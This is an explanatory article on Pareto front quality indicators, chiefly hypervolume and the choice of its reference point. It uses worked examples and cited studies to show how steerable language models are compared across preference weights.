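# Pareto front quality indicators for steerable language models

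## From preference weights to a set of points

Pareto front quality indicators are numbers that researchers use to compare steerable language models. A steerable model is a language model, or a recipe for combining several, that takes a set of preference weights from its user and should shift its behaviour to match. The weights are non-negative numbers that sum to one, and each sets how much one objective matters. An objective is a quality that responses are scored on, such as helpfulness or harmlessness, where a higher score is always better. A user who puts 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on harmlessness is asking for fuller answers than one who reverses them. Because the model behaves differently at each setting, no single score describes it. Researchers run it at several settings, plot its mean scores at each setting as a point, and reduce the set of points to a few indicators. Most of these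 indicators come from evolutionary multi-objective optimization, a field that uses simulated evolution to search for good compromises between conflicting goals.

### Why one model may have to serve several trade-offs

Developers commonly train a language model on human judgements of paired responses, where a labeller reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. *Panacea* (Zhong, Ma and colleagues, 2024), an early paper on steerable models, pointed out that this single mark hides a trade-off. One labeller cares more about detail and another more about safety, so the same pair can get opposite labels. Training on the pooled labels produces one model with one compromise, which suits some users badly. In the paper's example, children need an extremely safe assistant, while chemists already know the hazards and want the information. When Zhong and colleagues asked their own model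 how a car can be stolen, it refused at the harmlessness-only setting. At the helpfulness-only setting, it described several methods and added advice on securing the car.

The general argument is older than language models. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues made it in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) for software agents that learn by trial and error to pursue rewards. An engineer who combines several goals into one reward before training has to guess what the people affected would prefer, and those people never see the alternatives. The paper's example is a reservoir, where power production competes with irrigation and flood protection. When preferences change, an agent with a single fixed reward also needs retraining.

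There are several ways to build a steerable model:

- The most direct trains one policy (a model, seen as a rule for producing responses) for each setting of the weights, using the weighted sum of the objectives' scores as its reward.
- Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, trained one specialist per objective and then averaged the specialists' parameters in the proportions the user wants.
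- Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, write the weights into the prompt, as in "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", and train a single model to respond accordingly.
- Zhong and colleagues put the weights into adapters, small sets of trainable parameters added to a frozen network; Karouzos and Aletras (2026), in *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters*, give each objective its own adapter and mix the adapters by weight.

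A few methods need no training. In *MATO*, Luo, Vu and colleagues (2026) adjust next-token probabilities during generation, partly because they found that models given only a written description of the user's priorities often overemphasize some and neglect others.

The recipes require very different amounts of training. Covering eleven weightings of two objectives takes eleven training runs with separate policies but two with merged specialists. The same test can still compare all the recipes, because each takes a prompt and a set of weights and returns a response.

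### The evaluation, step by step

The procedure has changed little since 2024. For example, Karouzos and Aletras took their list of weights from Zhong and colleagues. Their experiment on helpfulness and harmlessness illustrates the procedure well.

The evaluator starts by choosing a sweep, the list of weights at which to run the model. With two objectives, the usual choice is $(w, 1-w)$ for $w = 0, 0.1, \dots, 1$, which gives eleven settings from harmlessness-only to helpfulness-only. Luo and colleagues used coarser steps of 0.2. A sweep matters because a model can do well at one setting and fail at others. Lee and colleagues trained models mostly on balanced weights and got a good range of trade-offs between harmlessness and helpfulness, but the same training collapsed the range when the objectives were humour and helpfulness.

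At each setting, the model then answers the same test prompts, which must not appear in the training data. Karouzos and Aletras generated one response per prompt. A scorer rates every response on every objective, whatever the weights, so even the harmlessness-only setting receives a helpfulness score. The scorer is usually a reward model, a second trained model that predicts how people would rate a response on one objective. Karouzos and Aletras used two published models from the Beaver family, one for helpfulness and one for harmfulness, and flipped the sign of the harmfulness score so that higher is better. Other tasks can be scored more directly. For mathematics problems with formatting instructions, they measured the share of correct answers and the share of instructions that the model followed.

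Averaging comes next. If $y_i$ is the response to prompt $x_i$ at weights $w$, and $r_k$ is the scorer for objective $k$, the mean score over $n$ prompts is

$$s_k(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_k(x_i, y_i).$$

The vector of these means, one per objective, is the model's point at $w$. A mean harmlessness of 6 can come from responses that all score 6 or from an even mix of 10s and 2s. Models with these two distributions would behave very differently in deployment, but every indicator uses only the means, so none can distinguish them.

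The last step is to plot the points, with one objective on each axis. On the base model Qwen3.5-9B, the adapter method of Karouzos and Aletras scored 5.501 on helpfulness and 8.622 on harmlessness at weights (0.4, 0.6). At (0.5, 0.5) it scored 5.586 and 8.487. Moving a tenth of the weight to helpfulness slightly raised the helpfulness score and slightly lowered the harmlessness score, as a user would hope.

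### Dominance and fronts

Dominance compares points without assuming how much each objective matters. A point $u$ dominates a point $v$ if $u_k \geq v_k$ on every objective $k$ and $u_k > v_k$ on at least one. In the same experiment, a baseline that reads its weights from the prompt scored (5.380, 8.164) at equal weights, with helpfulness listed first. The adapter method scored (5.586, 8.487), which dominates the baseline's point, so a user who cares only about these two scores has no reason to prefer the baseline there. Neither of the adapter method's two points dominates the other, since each is higher on one objective.

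A set's non-dominated points, or its front, are the points that no other point in the set dominates. A sweep can include points that are not on its front. On Qwen3.5-9B, ten of the adapter method's eleven settings were on its front, compared with five of the prompt-reading baseline's eleven. For each of the baseline's other six settings, a different setting did at least as well on every objective.

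The true Pareto front consists of the trade-offs that no achievable policy could improve on for one objective without losing on another. Nobody knows this front for language models. Rame and colleagues noted that even its definition depends on a training procedure, because a better starting model, better data or a better algorithm would move it. Zhong and colleagues listed the lack of a known true front as a limitation of their work. As a substitute, they trained eleven separate models, one for each setting in the sweep. Researchers commonly treated such a collection as an upper bound on what a single steerable model could reach, but their single model produced a better front than the eleven did, so the collection was not an upper bound. A curve labelled "Pareto front" in a paper on language models joins the best points that somebody measured, and much better trade-offs may be possible.

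### Models A and B

Dominance alone often fails to settle a comparison, as two invented models show. Each model is run at three settings, and each point lists helpfulness first and harmlessness second.

| Weights (helpfulness, harmlessness) | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 1): harmlessness only | (1, 9) | (4, 7) |
| (0.5, 0.5): equal | (5, 6) | (6, 6) |
| (1, 0): helpfulness only | (9, 1) | (7, 4) |

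On a plot with helpfulness on the horizontal axis and harmlessness on the vertical, model A's points run from the top left almost to the bottom right. Model B's points sit close together, up and to the right of the centre. Model A's scores therefore change much more than model B's when the user changes the preference weights.

Within each model no point dominates another, so each front contains all three of its model's points. Across the models, the only dominance is of A's (5, 6) by B's (6, 6). The rest are trade-offs. At the harmlessness-only setting, A scores two higher on harmlessness and B scores three higher on helpfulness.

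*Performance Assessment of Multiobjective Optimizers* (Zitzler, Thiele and colleagues, 2003) extended dominance from points to sets. Restated for scores where higher is better, its rule is that one set covers another if, for every point in the second, the first has a point at least as good on every objective. A set is better than another if it covers the other and is not covered in return, and the two are incomparable if neither covers the other. A and B are incomparable. B does not cover A because no point in B reaches 9 on either objective. A does not cover B because A's only point with harmlessness of at least 7 is (1, 9), which has lower helpfulness than B's point (4, 7).

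If A's end points were lowered to (1, 7) and (7, 1), each of B's points would dominate its counterpart in A, and the plot would show that B is better. Karouzos and Aletras found a similarly clear result on two of their four base models, where every baseline setting is dominated by at least one setting of their method. Elsewhere the fronts cross, as the original fronts of A and B do, and the better model depends on the user. Someone who wants only harmlessness should take A, which scores 9 to B's 7, but B is better for someone who wants both objectives equally.

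Zitzler and colleagues gave two reasons for comparing sets with a number. Researchers want to know how much better one set is or, if neither is better, in what respects each is ahead. Zitzler and colleagues defined a quality indicator as any function that assigns a real number to one or more sets of points. They acknowledged that such a summary loses information and rests on assumptions about the decision maker's preferences. A researcher whose indicator ranks A above B has in effect valued A's reach over B's stronger middle, perhaps without realizing it.

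Indicators are also useful because no single plot can directly show scores on four or more objectives. Zhong and colleagues tested up to ten, including humour, formality and conciseness, and used 715 settings of the weights for the largest problem. They could draw projections for the smaller problems, but relied on the indicators for the comparison with ten objectives.

### How the indicators reached language models

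Evolutionary algorithms keep a population of candidate solutions, discard the weak ones and recombine the rest. With several objectives, they naturally produce a set of compromises, and in the 1990s researchers in the field mostly compared these sets by eye. Zitzler and Thiele (1998), in *Multiobjective optimization using evolutionary algorithms*, proposed measuring the size of the region that a set dominates, now called hypervolume. Zitzler and Thiele (1999), in *Multiobjective Evolutionary Algorithms*, added the coverage of two sets, which is the share of one algorithm's solutions that the other algorithm's solutions match or dominate. They tried both measures on a packing problem with two to four knapsacks and up to 750 items, running every algorithm 30 times on each version. Using both still makes sense because hypervolume scores each algorithm on its own, while coverage can show that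 one algorithm's results dominate another's but not by how much. By the time of *A Novel Pareto-optimal Ranking Method for Comparing Multi-objective Optimization Algorithms* (2024), the common measures also included spacing, which describes how the points spread along a front, and generational distance, the average distance from a set's points to a representative Pareto front.

Researchers in multi-objective reinforcement learning adopted several of these tools. Xu, Tian and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction-Guided Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Robot Control*, trained simulated robots to balance goals such as running speed and energy efficiency. They used Zitzler and Thiele's hypervolume and, because they wanted dense fronts, added a sparsity measure, the average squared gap between neighbouring points. Hayes and colleagues objected to the use of hypervolume because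 a gain in it doesn't correspond to anything a user would recognise as value, and recommended measures based on users' utility instead.

Language model researchers adopted hypervolume. In 2023, Rame and colleagues reported a reversed form of it for summarization, measuring the area between the front and an ideal point, so lower is better. Separately trained policies did slightly better on news articles (0.340 against 0.367 for merged specialists), while merged specialists did slightly better on Reddit posts (1.176 against 1.186). A year later, Zhong and colleagues reported four indicators. Hypervolume was the primary one, and spacing and sparsity described how evenly the points lay. The inner product multiplied each score by its weight and added up the results, to check whether the scores corresponded to the weights.

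That last addition responds to a difference between the fields. An evolutionary algorithm produces a set of solutions, and a person picks one after seeing them all. The user of a steerable model picks weights, usually without seeing any plot, and gets whatever point the model produces for those weights. An indicator computed only from the points would give A the same value if its harmlessness-only and helpfulness-only settings were swapped. Newer measures also use the weights. *One Model for All* (2026) checks whether the order of a model's solutions agrees with the order of their preference weights, and Karouzos and Aletras count reversals, the steps in a sweep where an objective's weight rises and its mean score falls.

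| Indicator | What it needs | Question it should answer |
|---|---|---|
| Hypervolume | One set of points and a reference point, a poor score vector to measure from | How much of the score space do the points dominate? |
| Spacing | One set of points | Are the points evenly spread? |
| Sparsity | One set of points | How large are the gaps between neighbouring points? |
| Coverage of two sets | Two sets of points | What share of one model's points does the other match or dominate? |
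| Count of non-dominated points | One set of points | How many distinct, useful trade-offs does the sweep contain? |
| Generational distance | One set of points and a reference front, a stand-in for the true front | How far do the points lie from the best known ones? |
| Span | One set of points | How far can a user move each score? |
| Inner product | Points with their weights | Are scores high where the weights are high? |
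| Reversals | Points with their weights | How often does a score fall when its weight rises? |

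## Hypervolume

Hypervolume is the size of the region that a set of points dominates. It is an area with two objectives and a volume with three, and it extends to any larger number. Zitzler and Thiele originally called it the size of the space covered. Guerreiro, Fonseca and Paquete explain in *The Hypervolume Indicator* (2020) that it is appealing because one number reflects how close the points lie to the true front, how varied they are and how widely they spread.

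### Measuring the dominated region

A point dominates everything worse than itself, and that region has no lower limit until someone sets one. The evaluator therefore chooses a reference point $r$, a score vector poor enough to serve as the lower corner. Each point $p$ then dominates a box with $r$ and $p$ at opposite corners, and the hypervolume is the size of all the boxes taken together. Turned round for scores where higher is better, the definition that Guerreiro and colleagues give is

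$$HV(S; r) = \Lambda\Big(\bigcup_{p \in S,\; p \geq r} [r, p]\Big).$$

Here $S$ is the set of points, $[r, p]$ is the box between $r$ and $p$, and $\Lambda$ is area or volume, extended to any number of dimensions. The large cup means a union, so overlapping regions count only once. A point worse than $r$ on any objective has no box and adds nothing to the hypervolume.

For two objectives, the area is easy to calculate by hand. With the reference point at (0, 0), the points for models A and B, sorted from lowest helpfulness to highest, divide each model's region into vertical slices. Each slice runs from one point's helpfulness to the next, and its height is the harmlessness of the point at its right edge. Model A's slices run from 0 to 1 with height 9, from 1 to 5 with height 6, and from 5 to 9 with height 1.

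| Model | First slice | Second slice | Third slice | Hypervolume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 × 9 = 9 | 4 × 6 = 24 | 4 × 1 = 4 | 37 |
| B | 4 × 7 = 28 | 2 × 6 = 12 | 1 × 4 = 4 | 44 |

B scores higher, mainly because of its middle point. The point (6, 6) alone dominates an area of 36, almost as much as all three of A's points together. A's end points add little. Without (1, 9) A would still score 34, and without (9, 1) it would score 33, but without (5, 6) it would drop to 17. The area of a point's box is the product of its two scores, so a score of 1 on either objective makes the box thin, however high the other score is. With the reference point at (0, 0), balanced compromises score higher than extremes, although a different reference point can change that.

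Hypervolume doesn't reward even spacing. In *An Analysis of Quality Indicators Using Approximated Optimal Distributions*, Tanabe and Ishibuchi (2020) searched for the arrangement of points that maximizes each of nine indicators on eight shapes of front with three objectives. The best arrangement was often uneven. For hypervolume, researchers already knew that an uneven arrangement scores highest on a curved front. A model whose settings give smoothly graded trade-offs can therefore score below one whose points bunch together where they dominate the most space.

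### What a higher hypervolume proves

The main theoretical argument for hypervolume is that it respects dominance between sets. Suppose that a set $S$ covers a set $T$, meaning that for every point in $T$, some point in $S$ is at least as good on every objective. Each box belonging to $T$ then lies inside a box belonging to $S$, so $T$ cannot have the larger region. If $T$ does not also cover $S$, then $S$ contains a point $p$ that every point in $T$ falls short of on at least one objective. As long as $p$ beats the reference point on every objective, there is a small box of positive volume just below $p$ that $S$ dominates and $T$ does not, so $S$ scores strictly higher.

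This property is called Pareto compliance, or strict Pareto compliance in *Multiplicative Approximations, Optimal Hypervolume Distributions, and the Choice of the Reference Point* (2013). Few indicators have it, and in 2020 Tanabe and Ishibuchi described hypervolume as the only one known to. A competing indicator, which averages the distances from a reference front to the nearest measured points, can rank a dominated set above the set that dominates it. An improved version avoids these reversals but can still give the two sets the same score.

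The guarantee holds in only one direction. A scores 37 and B scores 44, so A cannot be better than B in the dominance sense. But B's higher score does not show that B covers A, and in this case the two are incomparable.

Pooling the two models' points shows this. The pooled set has a hypervolume of 48, which is 11 more than A alone and 4 more than B alone. The 4 units come from two strips that A dominates and B does not: one at the top left, with harmlessness between 7 and 9, and one at the bottom right, with helpfulness between 7 and 9. B's lead of 7 is the difference between the 11 units that only B dominates and the 4 that only A dominates. If B covered A, adding A's points would have left B's score at 44. Researchers who have both sets of points can run this check, provided every point beats the reference point on every objective. A reader who sees only 37 and 44 in a results table can't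 tell whether B covers A or each model dominates a region the other doesn't.

On a task with three objectives, Zhong and colleagues reported hypervolumes of 0.50 for their method and 0.29 for Rewarded Soups, Rame and colleagues' method of merging specialist models. They also wrote that their front dominates the other by a large margin. The evidence for this is their plot of the two fronts, since the same hypervolumes could also come from fronts that cross.

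### Computing it

With two objectives, nearly all the work is sorting. The evaluator first discards the dominated points, which add nothing because, as Yang and Ding (2007) note in *Novel algorithm to calculate hypervolume indicator of Pareto approximation set*, their boxes lie completely inside the boxes of the points that dominate them. If the remaining points in order of the first objective are $(x_1, y_1), \dots, (x_n, y_n)$, and $x_0$ is the reference point's first coordinate, then

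$$HV = \sum_{i=1}^{n} (x_i - x_{i-1})(y_i - r_2).$$

The time this takes grows in proportion to $n \log n$, which is negligible for a sweep of eleven settings.

With a third objective, the hypervolume is a sum of slab volumes instead of slice areas. Suppose a scorer for conciseness gave B's three points 2, 5 and 3, in the order of the earlier table. Between 5 and 3, only the middle point (6, 6) scores high enough to count, so the cross-section is 36 and the slab's volume is 2 × 36 = 72. Between 3 and 2, the point (7, 4) also counts, so the cross-section grows to 40 and the slab adds 40. Between 2 and 0, all three points count, so the cross-section is 44, the same as the two-objective area, and the slab adds 88. The hypervolume is 72 + 40 + 88 = 200.

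Dimension-sweep algorithms reduce a problem with $k$ objectives to a series of problems with $k-1$, and so on down to two. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used one whose running time grows as $n^{k-2} \log n$. A faster approach treats hypervolume as a case of Klee's measure problem, the general problem of finding the volume of a union of boxes with parallel sides. Yang and Ding give its running time as $n \log n + n^{k/2}$.

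The difference matters when there are many objectives. Zhong and colleagues' largest evaluation had 715 settings and ten objectives, which makes $n^{k-2}$ about $7 \times 10^{22}$ and $n^{k/2}$ about $2 \times 10^{14}$. These are worst-case growth rates without constant factors, and much research has gone into algorithms that run faster in practice. *Improved Quick Hypervolume Algorithm* (2016) lists three leading exact algorithms: Quick Hypervolume, the Hypervolume Box Decomposition Algorithm and the Walking Fish Group algorithm.

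According to *Multiplicative Approximations, Optimal Hypervolume Distributions, and the Choice of the Reference Point*, Bringmann and Friedrich proved that the running time of any exact hypervolume algorithm must grow faster than any polynomial in the number of objectives unless P = NP. Few computer scientists expect P = NP, which would mean that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve.

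Monte Carlo sampling estimates hypervolume without calculating it exactly. The evaluator draws random points from a box of known size and counts the share that at least one measured point matches or beats on every objective. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *One Policy, Many Styles*, did this for simulated humanoid robots that adjust their walking style to a user's weights on five objectives, such as energy use and arm swing. They drew 200,000 points from a space where each score runs from 0 to 1, and their best method had a hypervolume of 0.316. With that many samples, the sampling error is about 0.001, far less than the standard deviation of 0.016 between training runs.

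The work per sample grows only in proportion to the number of measured points and the number of objectives, so sampling is still practical with ten objectives, where exact methods may be too slow. Its relative error is larger when the region is small. If the hypervolume were 0.001, only about 200 of the 200,000 samples would land inside the region, and the chance error would be about 7% of the value.

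### The effect of adding objectives

Hypervolume can shrink quickly as objectives are added, because each objective multiplies in another factor. On a scale from 0 to 1, with the reference point at 0, a model that scores 0.5 on everything has a hypervolume of 0.25 with two objectives, about 0.03 with five and about 0.001 with ten. Relative differences between models also grow with the number of objectives. If one model's scores lie $c$ times as far from the reference point as another's on each of $k$ objectives, its hypervolume is $c^k$ times as large. The $k$th root of the ratio between two hypervolumes therefore gives the improvement per objective that would produce that ratio if every objective improved by the same factor.

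The best-known case for language models is the set of chat experiments by Zhong and colleagues. They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct answer ordinary instructions in each of up to ten styles, including humorous, philosophical, sycophantic and expert, and used the answers as training data. They trained a single model, Panacea, on all the styles, and a separate specialist model on each style for Rewarded Soups. The last two columns below are derived from their figures.

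| Objectives | Rewarded Soups | Panacea | Ratio | Equivalent gain per objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 1.7 | 20% |
| 4 | 0.14 | 0.38 | 2.7 | 28% |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.33 | 4.1 | 33% |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 12 | 28% |

Zhong and colleagues called the ten-objective result an order of magnitude better and concluded that Panacea's advantage grows as objectives are added. The hypervolume ratio does grow, from 1.7 to 12. But a twelvefold ratio in ten dimensions is equivalent to scores about 28% further from the reference point on each objective, which is a solid improvement but far less than tenfold. The per-objective gain was no larger with ten objectives than with four.

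Rounding also makes the twelvefold figure imprecise. A value printed as 0.01 could be anything from 0.005 to 0.015, and one printed as 0.12 anything from 0.115 to 0.125, so the true ratio could be as low as 7.7 or as high as 25. Taking the tenth root narrows this range to a difference of 23% to 38% per objective.

Raw hypervolume ratios can be misleading when the number of objectives differs, as the same paper's experiments on two objectives show. When Zhong and colleagues trained a Llama 1 model by reinforcement learning for helpfulness and harmlessness, Panacea's hypervolume was 915 and Rewarded Soups' was 517. The ratio is only 1.8, compared with 12 for ten objectives, but the gain per objective is 33%, slightly more than in the ten-objective case. When they trained the same base model directly on labelled pairs of responses and scored it by how often it preferred the better response,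 the hypervolumes were 0.322 and 0.319, a gain of 0.5% per objective. All these percentages depend on the reference point, so they are a rough guide to size and do not replace the scores.

Hypervolume alone doesn't show whether a robot responds to its weights. Huang and colleagues noted that a robot that ignored its weights and scored about 0.5 on each of five objectives would have a hypervolume of about 0.03. Their methods scored between 0.10 and 0.32, and they took this as a sign that all of them responded to the weights. But a robot that ignored its weights would have a hypervolume of about 0.11 if it scored 0.64 on every objective, and about 0.33 if it scored 0.80. Huang and colleagues had better evidence in their separate measurements of how each score changed with its weight.

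With many objectives, hypervolume also becomes sensitive to single points. Reymond, Bargiacchi and Nowé (2022) warned in *Pareto Conditioned Networks*, a paper on reinforcement learning with several objectives, that adding or removing one point can change the value wildly, especially when the point lies near an extreme. Suppose a model's only point scores 0.5 on every objective, and a second setting adds a point that scores 0.1 on the last objective and 0.7 on all the others. With two objectives, the new point raises the hypervolume by 8%, from 0.25 to 0.27. With ten, it makes the hypervolume almost five times as large. In both cases, a user who cares about the last objective gains nothing.

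### What a gain means to a user

Reymond and colleagues also agreed with Hayes and colleagues that a gain in hypervolume has no clear value to a user, and warned that a large gain may barely change how well the model serves people. B's lead of 7 over A is measured in helpfulness multiplied by harmlessness, a quantity nobody wants for its own sake.

The robot experiments by Huang and colleagues support the complaint. The researchers also computed expected utility, the weighted sum of a model's scores averaged over many sampled weights. In one simulator, the best method had 2.9 times the hypervolume of the runner-up but only 34% more expected utility. In a second simulator, the best method had 25% more hypervolume than the worst but 1% more expected utility. Someone who read only the hypervolumes would greatly overestimate the gain to users, at least if users value the objectives as a weighted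 sum.

Hypervolume can be interpreted in terms of users by treating each point in the sampling method as one user's minimum requirements. On scores from 0 to 10, for example, a user might require helpfulness of at least 3 and harmlessness of at least 6. If all combinations of requirements were equally common, 37% of users could find a setting of A that satisfied them, and 44% could find one for B. That assumption is weak. Hardly anyone would be content with a harmlessness score of 1, but hypervolume gives that requirement the same weight as any other.

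The usual defence of hypervolume is that it can be computed without knowing the true front. Reymond and colleagues preferred an indicator that gives the largest shortfall a user could suffer on any objective compared with the true front. This is much easier to interpret than hypervolume, but they acknowledged that it works only on test problems whose true front is known, which rules out using its exact form for language models.

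Hypervolume can be computed without knowing the true front, which is a good reason to prefer it to indicators that need the true front. This is not a reason to prefer it to expected utility, which doesn't need the true front either. Expected utility requires an assumption about which weights users choose, but hypervolume also makes an assumption, because it treats every part of the score space as equally valuable. In return, hypervolume is Pareto compliant and allows models to be compared without deciding how users combine their objectives.

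### Training on hypervolume

Some researchers have gone further and used hypervolume to train models. The basic quantity is the increase that a new point brings, which Guerreiro and colleagues call its contribution. For a point $p$ that is not yet in the set $S$, it is

$$\Delta HV(p, S) = HV(S \cup \{p\}) - HV(S).$$

If A gained a setting that scored (6, 6), its hypervolume would rise from 37 to 42, so the setting's contribution would be 5. A setting that scored (4, 5) would contribute nothing, because (5, 6) already dominates it. Evolutionary algorithms have long used contributions to decide which candidates to keep. The same method suits language model training, where each update produces a slightly different model and therefore a new point.

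Lu and colleagues used the contribution to strengthen or weaken the reward. They trained models to solve mathematics problems with three objectives: a correct answer, a short response and clear steps. Simple rules scored each one as 0 or 1. The clarity rule, for example, looked for words such as "first" and "second". Training then repeated four steps:

1. The model answers a batch of problems, and the trainer combines the three scores for each answer using weights fixed in advance.
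2. The trainer multiplies every combined reward in the batch by a common factor and updates the model.
3. The trainer tests the updated model on separate problems and works out how much its point adds to the hypervolume of the best points so far.
4. That increase sets the factor for the next batch.

The factor is

$$0.5 + 1.5 \tanh(\Delta HV),$$

where tanh is a function that rises from 0 and levels off at 1. An update that adds nothing gives a factor of 0.5, and a very large increase gives a factor close to 2. Lu and colleagues kept the floor at 0.5 because rewards of zero led to longer and worse responses. The front in this method consists of successive versions of one model during training. The user of the finished model has no weights to adjust, so the method is a way to train for a fixed trade-off and does not produce a steerable model.

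The main experiments compared the new method with ordinary training on Qwen3-8B, using three reinforcement learning algorithms (GRPO, REINFORCE and RLOO) and three sets of objective weights. Each score was averaged over the front from each run. The new method was better on all three objectives in four of the nine comparisons, and in 19 of 27 cases when each objective is counted separately. In one of those four comparisons, which used REINFORCE with extra weight on short, clear responses, accuracy rose from 0.778 to 0.790, average length fell from 676 to 618 tokens and clarity rose from 0.985 to 1.000.

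These gains are small, and some are open to doubt. The REINFORCE figures come from the fastest of three runs for each method, because repeated runs varied a lot. Training also did not speed up overall, since the number of steps needed to reach the front fell by 2.5 with GRPO but rose by 1.7 with REINFORCE and 1.4 with RLOO. With equal weights on the three objectives, REINFORCE received the largest factors and did worse than ordinary training on accuracy and clarity. Lu and colleagues attributed this to overly aggressive updates.

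Standard GRPO subtracts the average reward of the answers to the same problem and divides by their standard deviation, so a factor common to the whole batch cancels out. Unless Lu and colleagues changed that step, the factor would have had little or no effect on the GRPO runs, and the differences there are probably due to chance.

The tanh also makes the method depend on the units of the rewards. The new setting that raised A's hypervolume by 5 would get a factor of 2.00, the maximum, because tanh(5) is almost exactly 1. If the same scores ran from 0 to 1 instead of from 0 to 10, the same improvement would raise the hypervolume by 0.05, and the factor would be 0.57, close to the minimum.

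With rewards between 0 and 1, as in these experiments, most hypervolume increases late in training are likely to be tiny. A model with accuracy 0.83, conciseness 0.5 and clarity 0.95 that gained one percentage point of accuracy would increase the hypervolume, measured from zero, by less than 0.005 and would receive a factor of about 0.507. Lu and colleagues also tried a version with tanh(3ΔHV), which has the same effect as measuring hypervolume in units a third the size. They chose between the versions based on how stable training was, so anyone who applies the method to rewards on another scale would have to tune it again.

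Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024) used hypervolume as the training objective in *Multi-Objective Alignment of Large Language Models Through Hypervolume Maximization*. They trained several policies together, usually five, that share all but the final layer of one network. Users don't have to specify weights for the objectives beforehand, because they can look at what the trained policies do and pick one.

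For two policies and two objectives, the quantity to maximize is the total area of the two policies' boxes minus their overlap. Larger boxes mean better policies, and a smaller overlap means more varied ones. With more policies, the formula subtracts the overlap of every pair, adds back the overlap of every three, and keeps alternating for larger groups. For model B, the boxes add up to 28 + 36 + 28, the pairs subtract 24 + 16 + 24, and the overlap of all three adds back 16, which again gives 44. The number of terms roughly doubles with each extra policy, from 31 for five policies to over a million for twenty. Mukherjee and colleagues proposed random sampling for larger numbers of policies but didn't need it for five.

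In this method, each side of a box measures how likely the policy is to produce the responses in a fixed dataset, with more weight on responses that score well on that objective. The training program can calculate this without generating any text. In evaluation, however, the points are the scores of newly generated responses, so a larger hypervolume in training does not guarantee a larger one in evaluation.

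Mukherjee and colleagues compared a new method with two baselines by checking whether one plotted front dominated another. One baseline puts the desired rewards in the prompt, and the other trains a separate model for each set of weights. They ran four tasks, including harmlessness with helpfulness and harmlessness with humour, with three models: one with 350 million parameters, one with 6.7 billion, and the smaller one after extra training on its own high-scoring responses. The new method dominated each baseline in eight of the twelve comparisons. On harmlessness with helpfulness, the most common test for steerable models, it dominated both baselines with the small model, only one with the large model, and neither after the extra training.

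Their points also differ from those of an ordinary sweep. They sorted 200 prompts into clusters of similar prompts and plotted each policy's average scores on each cluster separately. A policy can therefore extend its front by scoring well on one easy cluster, even if its average over all prompts is unremarkable.

*Balancing Rewards in Text Summarization* (2025) later used hypervolume in GRPO training for summarization. UniEval, an automatic evaluator, rates each summary on several qualities, and a separate constraint controls length. Training starts from a base model and skips the usual first stage of training on example summaries, so it relies on the hypervolume signal from the beginning.

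## The reference point

Hypervolume is Pareto compliant, so when one model's points cover another's, the choice of reference point cannot reverse their ranking, as long as the evaluator uses the same point for both. When fronts cross, as those of A and B do, the reference point can determine which model scores higher.

### A distant reference point

From (0, 0), B leads A by 44 to 37. Suppose the evaluator moves the reference point to $(-r, -r)$, with $r$ above zero. Each model's region gains a strip on the left that is $r$ wide and as tall as the model's best harmlessness score. It also gains a strip along the bottom that is $r$ deep and as long as the best helpfulness score, and an $r$ by $r$ square in the corner. A's best scores are 9 and 9, and B's are 7 and 7, so

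$$HV_A = r^2 + 18r + 37, \qquad HV_B = r^2 + 14r + 44.$$

B's lead is $7 - 4r$. It disappears at $r = 1.75$, and A leads from every point further out.

| Reference point | A | B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 12 | 20 | B by 67% |
| (1, 1) | 20 | 31 | B by 55% |
| (0, 0) | 37 | 44 | B by 19% |
| (−1.75, −1.75) | 71.6 | 71.6 | Tie |
| (−5, −5) | 152 | 139 | A by 9% |
| (−100, −100) | 11,837 | 11,444 | A by 3% |

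As the reference point moves farther away, the percentage lead shrinks because the square in the corner is the same for both models and makes up a growing share of the total.

The same reasoning gives a general rule for two objectives. Let $H$ be a model's hypervolume from (0, 0), and let $x_{\max}$ and $y_{\max}$ be its best helpfulness and harmlessness scores. If no point has a negative score, lowering the reference point by $a$ on helpfulness and $b$ on harmlessness gives

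$$HV = H + a\,y_{\max} + b\,x_{\max} + ab.$$

The last term is the same for every model and $H$ stays fixed, so when the reference point is far away, the ranking depends on $a\,y_{\max} + b\,x_{\max}$. With equal shifts, this is proportional to the sum of the model's best scores on the two axes, and the compromises between the ends only break ties. A model with just two points, (0, 9.5) and (9.5, 0), offers no useful compromise and has a hypervolume of zero from (0, 0), but it still overtakes B at $r = 8.8$ and A at $r = 37$.

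Lowering the reference value for helpfulness increases the credit for the best *harmlessness* score, because that score sets the height of the new strip. A overtakes B when the two shifts add up to more than 3.5, so an evaluator could reverse the ranking by lowering only the helpfulness value to −4.

With three objectives and equal shifts, the hypervolume is $r^3$, plus $r^2$ times the sum of the three best scores, plus $r$ times the sum of the areas that the model dominates on each pair of objectives, plus $H$. The best scores again determine the ranking when the reference point is far away, but at moderate distances the pairwise areas also affect it.

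### A close reference point

Moving the reference point closer has the opposite effect. At (1, 1), A's end points (1, 9) and (9, 1) each equal the reference point on one objective, so their boxes have no area. All of A's 20 units come from (5, 6), and a model with only that point would score the same. At (5, 5), A scores 0 and B scores 1, although only A reaches 9 on either objective.

The point (1, 1) is the nadir point of the two models' pooled front, so it combines the worst score on each objective among the non-dominated points. A common rule in evolutionary optimization places the reference point slightly beyond the nadir. *On Scalability of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms on Combinatorial Optimisation Problems* (Tang, Liang and Li, 2026) found that this rule fails when some methods are much weaker than others. The paper compared four algorithms on routing, packing and similar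 problems with up to 5,000 variables. On the large problems, the weak algorithms' solutions could all fall beyond the reference point, leaving only the best algorithm with a hypervolume above zero. The hypervolumes then don't show how far behind the other algorithms were, or which of them came second.

A similar problem affects the main results in *APEX* (2026), a paper on training an image generator for four objectives: legible text, human preference, freedom from visual defects, and aesthetics. The paper uses the base model's scores as the reference point. One comparison model, trained only on legible text, raised text accuracy from 0.59 to 0.92 and also improved on human preference. But its defect score fell from 4.07 to 4.06 and its aesthetic score from 5.39 to 5.32, so its hypervolume was zero.

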